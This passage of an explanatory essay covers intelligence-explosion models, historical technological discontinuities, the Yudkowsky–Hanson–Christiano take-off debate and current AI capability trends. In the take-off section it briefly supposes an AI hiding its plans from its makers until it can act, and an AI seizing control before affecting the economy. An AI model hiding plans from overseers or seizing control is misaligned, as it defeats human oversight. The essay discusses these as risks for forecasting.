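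Jones's law already allows for duplication through the exponent λ. But with any λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, make and test changes, probably several times over. Better tools could raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line could let engineers test many changes at once.

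Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. Research is then limited by the number of researchers or by the number who can usefully work at the same time, whichever is lower. If λ is 0.6 and a company's workforce grows 10,000-fold, Jones's law implies that progress becomes about 250 times as fast. But if the company's tools can keep only 100 times the original workforce usefully busy, progress becomes only 16 times as fast.

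He distinguishes three possible outcomes after full automation:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

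In the efficiency model, the number of digital researchers doubles whenever efficiency doubles. With r = 1.39, an explosion requires the number who can usefully work at once to rise by more than 65 per cent with each doubling. Li and colleagues derive an equivalent threshold for researchers whom a company diverts to other work, such as safety. By their figures, growth is exponential instead of reaching a singularity if 47 per cent of the researchers are unavailable when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable. It would not be surprising for shares that large to be idle in a workforce that had grown from thousands to millions.

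This is why estimates of r from past growth may mislead. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than difficulty in dividing up the work. Past data therefore measure what extra researchers achieve when the work can still be divided among them. An r below 1 would still be evidence against an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen.

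His argument rests on two limits. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but do not make each one faster. Researchers must also share results and avoid repeating one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an earlier version of his argument and credits him with the point that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder to share.

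Digital researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their complete records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but not to remove the limit. At present their similarity is also a weakness. He suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. Each digital researcher could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding more researchers.

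Nobody has measured how quickly parallelisation technology improves. In one small experiment, *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared a single automated laboratory with three working in parallel. The three reached the same levels of accuracy sooner, but they cost about $280 instead of $92 and duplicated some work. This duplication doesn't establish an upper limit on the number of useful researchers. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping and how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

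### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a minimum and each round improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Research is fully automated and the rounds are as short as they can be. Growth is exponential again, but at the pace of machines.
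4. AI approaches a ceiling on its ability, and growth slows to a plateau.

Suppose that the second phase begins with a round of six months, that each round doubles AI's ability, and that each is 10 per cent shorter than the last until rounds reach a minimum of one month. Reaching that minimum takes 17 rounds, or 50 months, during which ability grows about 130,000-fold. A singular curve fitted to those 50 months would match them very closely and reach infinity in month 60. Ability would in fact stay finite, doubling every month from then on, but by month 60 it would still have grown by a further factor of about a thousand.

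The order of the last two phases isn't certain. AI could reach its ceiling while the rounds are still getting shorter, in which case there would be no steady exponential growth at machine speed.

Ord thinks automating research could be dangerous even without a singularity. If automation made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the progress curve, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers make in a decade, along with many of the same dangers as a singularity.

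## What counts as a discontinuity

Ord's four phases include an enormous acceleration, but no quantity in them becomes infinite. Whether they contain a discontinuity depends on what the word means. Writers on the singularity use it in at least four senses:

| Sense | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| A value in an equation becomes infinite | World population in von Foerster's formula, on 13 November 2026 | A machine's average time between failures, once it stops making mistakes |
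| Growth changes to a new regime | Book production in Western Europe, which doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it | World output, which doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had shrunk in the two centuries before |
| One step brings many years' worth of earlier progress | The first nuclear weapons, worth about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram | The steamship *Great Eastern*, about 400 years ahead of one trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of another |
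| A steady change looks sudden to observers | A steadily improving machine that seems to leap ahead as it passes the human level | The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, far faster than any ship, in a type of machine that had improved gradually |

The growth after 1300 is a borderline case because part of it may have been a recovery. Whether the other borderline cases count as discontinuities depends on which measure or trend one chooses.

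### Jumps in past technology

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of other technologies to judge how likely AI is to advance in a jump. The researchers measured the size of each jump in years. They first decided whether past progress on a measure was linear or exponential, then compared each new record with the level they would have expected by that date. Suppose that the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units and that records had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 units would then represent 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

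The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend regular enough for the new record to be clearly out of line. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years across 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large jumps were also robust.

Ten events produced those 14 jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German First World War artillery piece), nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that works above 90 kelvin. About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The share among all technologies is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

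Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that jumps often came with a sharp change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in fourteen of them at least one coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. Progress can also stall after a jump. Egyptian pyramids went from 62.5 metres at Djoser to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years.

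Thresholds explain some of the other jumps. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast liner. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes needed a range of some 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and by the time they had it, in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the liners. The threshold for missiles was even stricter. A ballistic missile flies most of the way without power, so it has to start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane in the data flew at 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who had watched rockets improve could have forecast the jump.

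Two of the jumps depended less on what engineers could build than on what someone wanted built. Armies could perhaps have built something like the Paris Gun earlier, but it was too inaccurate for anything except frightening a city's residents. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and Grace finds little reason for it beyond the enthusiasm of its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel.

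An advance's fame is a poor predictor of whether it was a discontinuity. American deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin came into wide use. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was at most a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018.

In an average year, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump. But these jumps made up about 14 per cent of all progress. The second figure is more relevant to whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely in AI than in other technologies, but leaves the question open.

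### The dispute over AI take-off

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about its form in 2008. Yudkowsky expects it to be sudden and local. One project would build an AI that can improve itself, and that AI would overtake everyone else while the world economy was still growing at an ordinary rate.

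Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. A chimpanzee's brain has most of the features of a human one, yet chimpanzees have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. A fairly small evolutionary change produced many abilities together, and AI researchers might come across a similar change. Yudkowsky adds that a technology can improve smoothly and still have sudden effects. For example, a nuclear pile produces hardly any power until it reaches the critical point. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95 per cent of its plans from its makers would have reason to wait until it could hide all of them before acting.

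Hanson expected the change to spread across the whole economy. He thought useful abilities depend on many separate parts, which many firms develop, sell and copy, so no single project could outgrow the rest of the world. Take-off would still be fast, since the economy would double every few weeks in his next growth mode. The record of AI since 2008 partly supports Yudkowsky, because a single language model now does many kinds of work that might have needed separate systems. It also partly supports Hanson, since several rival companies have models of similar ability.

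Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, took up some of Hanson's arguments and added others. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That weaker AI would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. AI would therefore have large effects earlier than in Yudkowsky's scenario, though the whole process may still take only a few years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano nevertheless put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

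He answers the argument from chimpanzees by pointing out that evolution was not selecting them for skill with technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, and people usually improve the things they care about in small steps. Data on past technologies give this some support. AI Impacts found 73 jumps in 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships. It found only two, neither of them large, in six trends that came close to measuring how well a product served its purpose. But six trends is a small sample, and Yudkowsky can reply that nobody has optimised anything like general intelligence before. The human case shows that a jump in ability is possible but not how likely one is, because it happened once and under different conditions.

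The three are therefore discussing different kinds of discontinuity. Yudkowsky predicts a jump within one project, while Hanson predicts a change of regime in the whole economy. Christiano thinks a jump in world output is unlikely, but his view is compatible with a new regime and even with growth that tends toward infinity.

### Why fast growth can pass Christiano's test

Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement precise. Take-off is slow if the world economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, about five times the recent rate. Even a slow take-off would involve growth far faster than any the world economy has seen.

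Even growth towards a finite-time singularity can pass the test for a slow take-off. If output is proportional to 1/(T − t), it doubles whenever the time left until T halves. It doubles between eight and four years before T, again by two years before T, and again by one year before T. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this take-off counts as slow, although output becomes infinite eight years after the four-year doubling started. If output X follows X′ = gX^φ for long enough, it fails the test only when φ is above 3.

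*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI might become superintelligent before it makes much difference to world output. A reply uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at one unit a year and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output also reaches one unit, because the total then goes from two units to four. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1 per cent of human output.

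In those four years total output grows 1.98-fold, just short of the doubling the test requires. If human output also grows by 3 per cent a year, total output grows 2.2-fold over the four years before the one-year doubling, and the take-off counts as slow. People living through the two cases would hardly notice the difference. In the first case, the economy grows by 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent in successive years.

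Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Impacts, checked whether past growth passed a general version of the test, in which a doubling in *n* years must come after a doubling that took at most 4*n* years. World output failed between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution passed, so it was a slow take-off by this standard. The two failures depend on the least reliable part of the record, and they are weak evidence that the world economy can speed up this abruptly.

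Yudkowsky's strongest objection is to the use of world output, because regulation and slow adoption can hold back a technology's economic effects long after it works. His example is vaccines, which researchers can now design in a day but which take far longer to test and approve. If an AI seized control before it affected the economy, the test would give no warning. The test is useful for stating the disagreement clearly, but waiting for a four-year doubling before taking precautions would be dangerous.

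### How the answer depends on the measure

Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable counts as a discontinuity depends on the length of the messages sent. For short messages, the gain in speed equalled more than 2,000 years of progress. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

The scale matters as well as the quantity. A chess program's rating can rise in a straight line while its odds of winning grow exponentially, because ratings are logarithms. Ord examines more generally what happens to a measure A when researchers replace it with its logarithm:

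| Rule for A | Growth of A | Growth of log A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ = A | Exponential | Linear | No |
| A′ = A log A | Doubly exponential | Exponential | No |
| A′ = A² | Hyperbolic | Slower, but infinite on the same date | Yes, in both |

Taking logarithms can therefore remove super-exponential growth, as in the second row, but it can't remove a singularity. If neither of two measures can grow without bound unless the other does too, any singularity occurs on the same date in both.

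A steady rise in accuracy can make the time between failures grow without limit. Suppose a machine fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a year. Its accuracy rises from 90 per cent to 95 per cent after five years, 99 per cent after nine and 100 per cent after ten. Over the same period, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20, then to 100, then to infinity. This curve is an exact hyperbola, but it reaches infinity only because the machine has stopped making mistakes.

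Measuring a jump in years, as AI Impacts does, avoids the choice of scale. A chess program that is four years ahead of the trend in ratings is also four years ahead in its odds of winning, provided that the trend is the same on both scales. But the result depends on the shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead if ships were growing exponentially. Grace found that the Royal Navy's largest ships followed something closer to a hyperbola, which would reach infinite size in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and no ship launched at that time could have been much further ahead, because the curve reached infinity so soon. In reality, about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

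### What current measures of AI can show

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 update puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. This looks like a modest increase in the rate of progress in 2024 followed by steady progress, even though AI has taken over a growing share of AI research. But if index points work like chess ratings, a steady rise in points could equally describe exponential growth in ability.

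METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length of task that a system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days on data since 2024, compared with about 196 days on data since 2019. Later estimates show slower growth. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months. Exponential growth at a faster but constant rate since 2024 fits these figures at least as well as continuing acceleration does.

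METR's measure has also reached the end of its range. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Until METR has longer tasks, the measure can't show whether progress has since jumped, slowed or sped up again. An infinite reading also wouldn't mean infinite intelligence. Ord compares the measure to a time between failures, because it would become infinite if a system did this kind of computer work with perfect reliability, even if the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

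Both trends are so steep that the thresholds from the history of technology are almost useless for them. Epoch AI's index rises 15 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 150 points, while the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was 41. METR's measure doubles every 89 days, so a ten-year jump would mean tasks two trillion times as long. A system only one year ahead of that trend would handle tasks 17 times as long as expected, which would alarm most observers. The lack of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds.

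An effect can also be abrupt while the index rises smoothly. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes the job 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. An employer might find one model useless for the job and hand the whole job to the next, even though the trend had not changed. As with the rockets, someone who had tracked the reliability of each step could have predicted the change.
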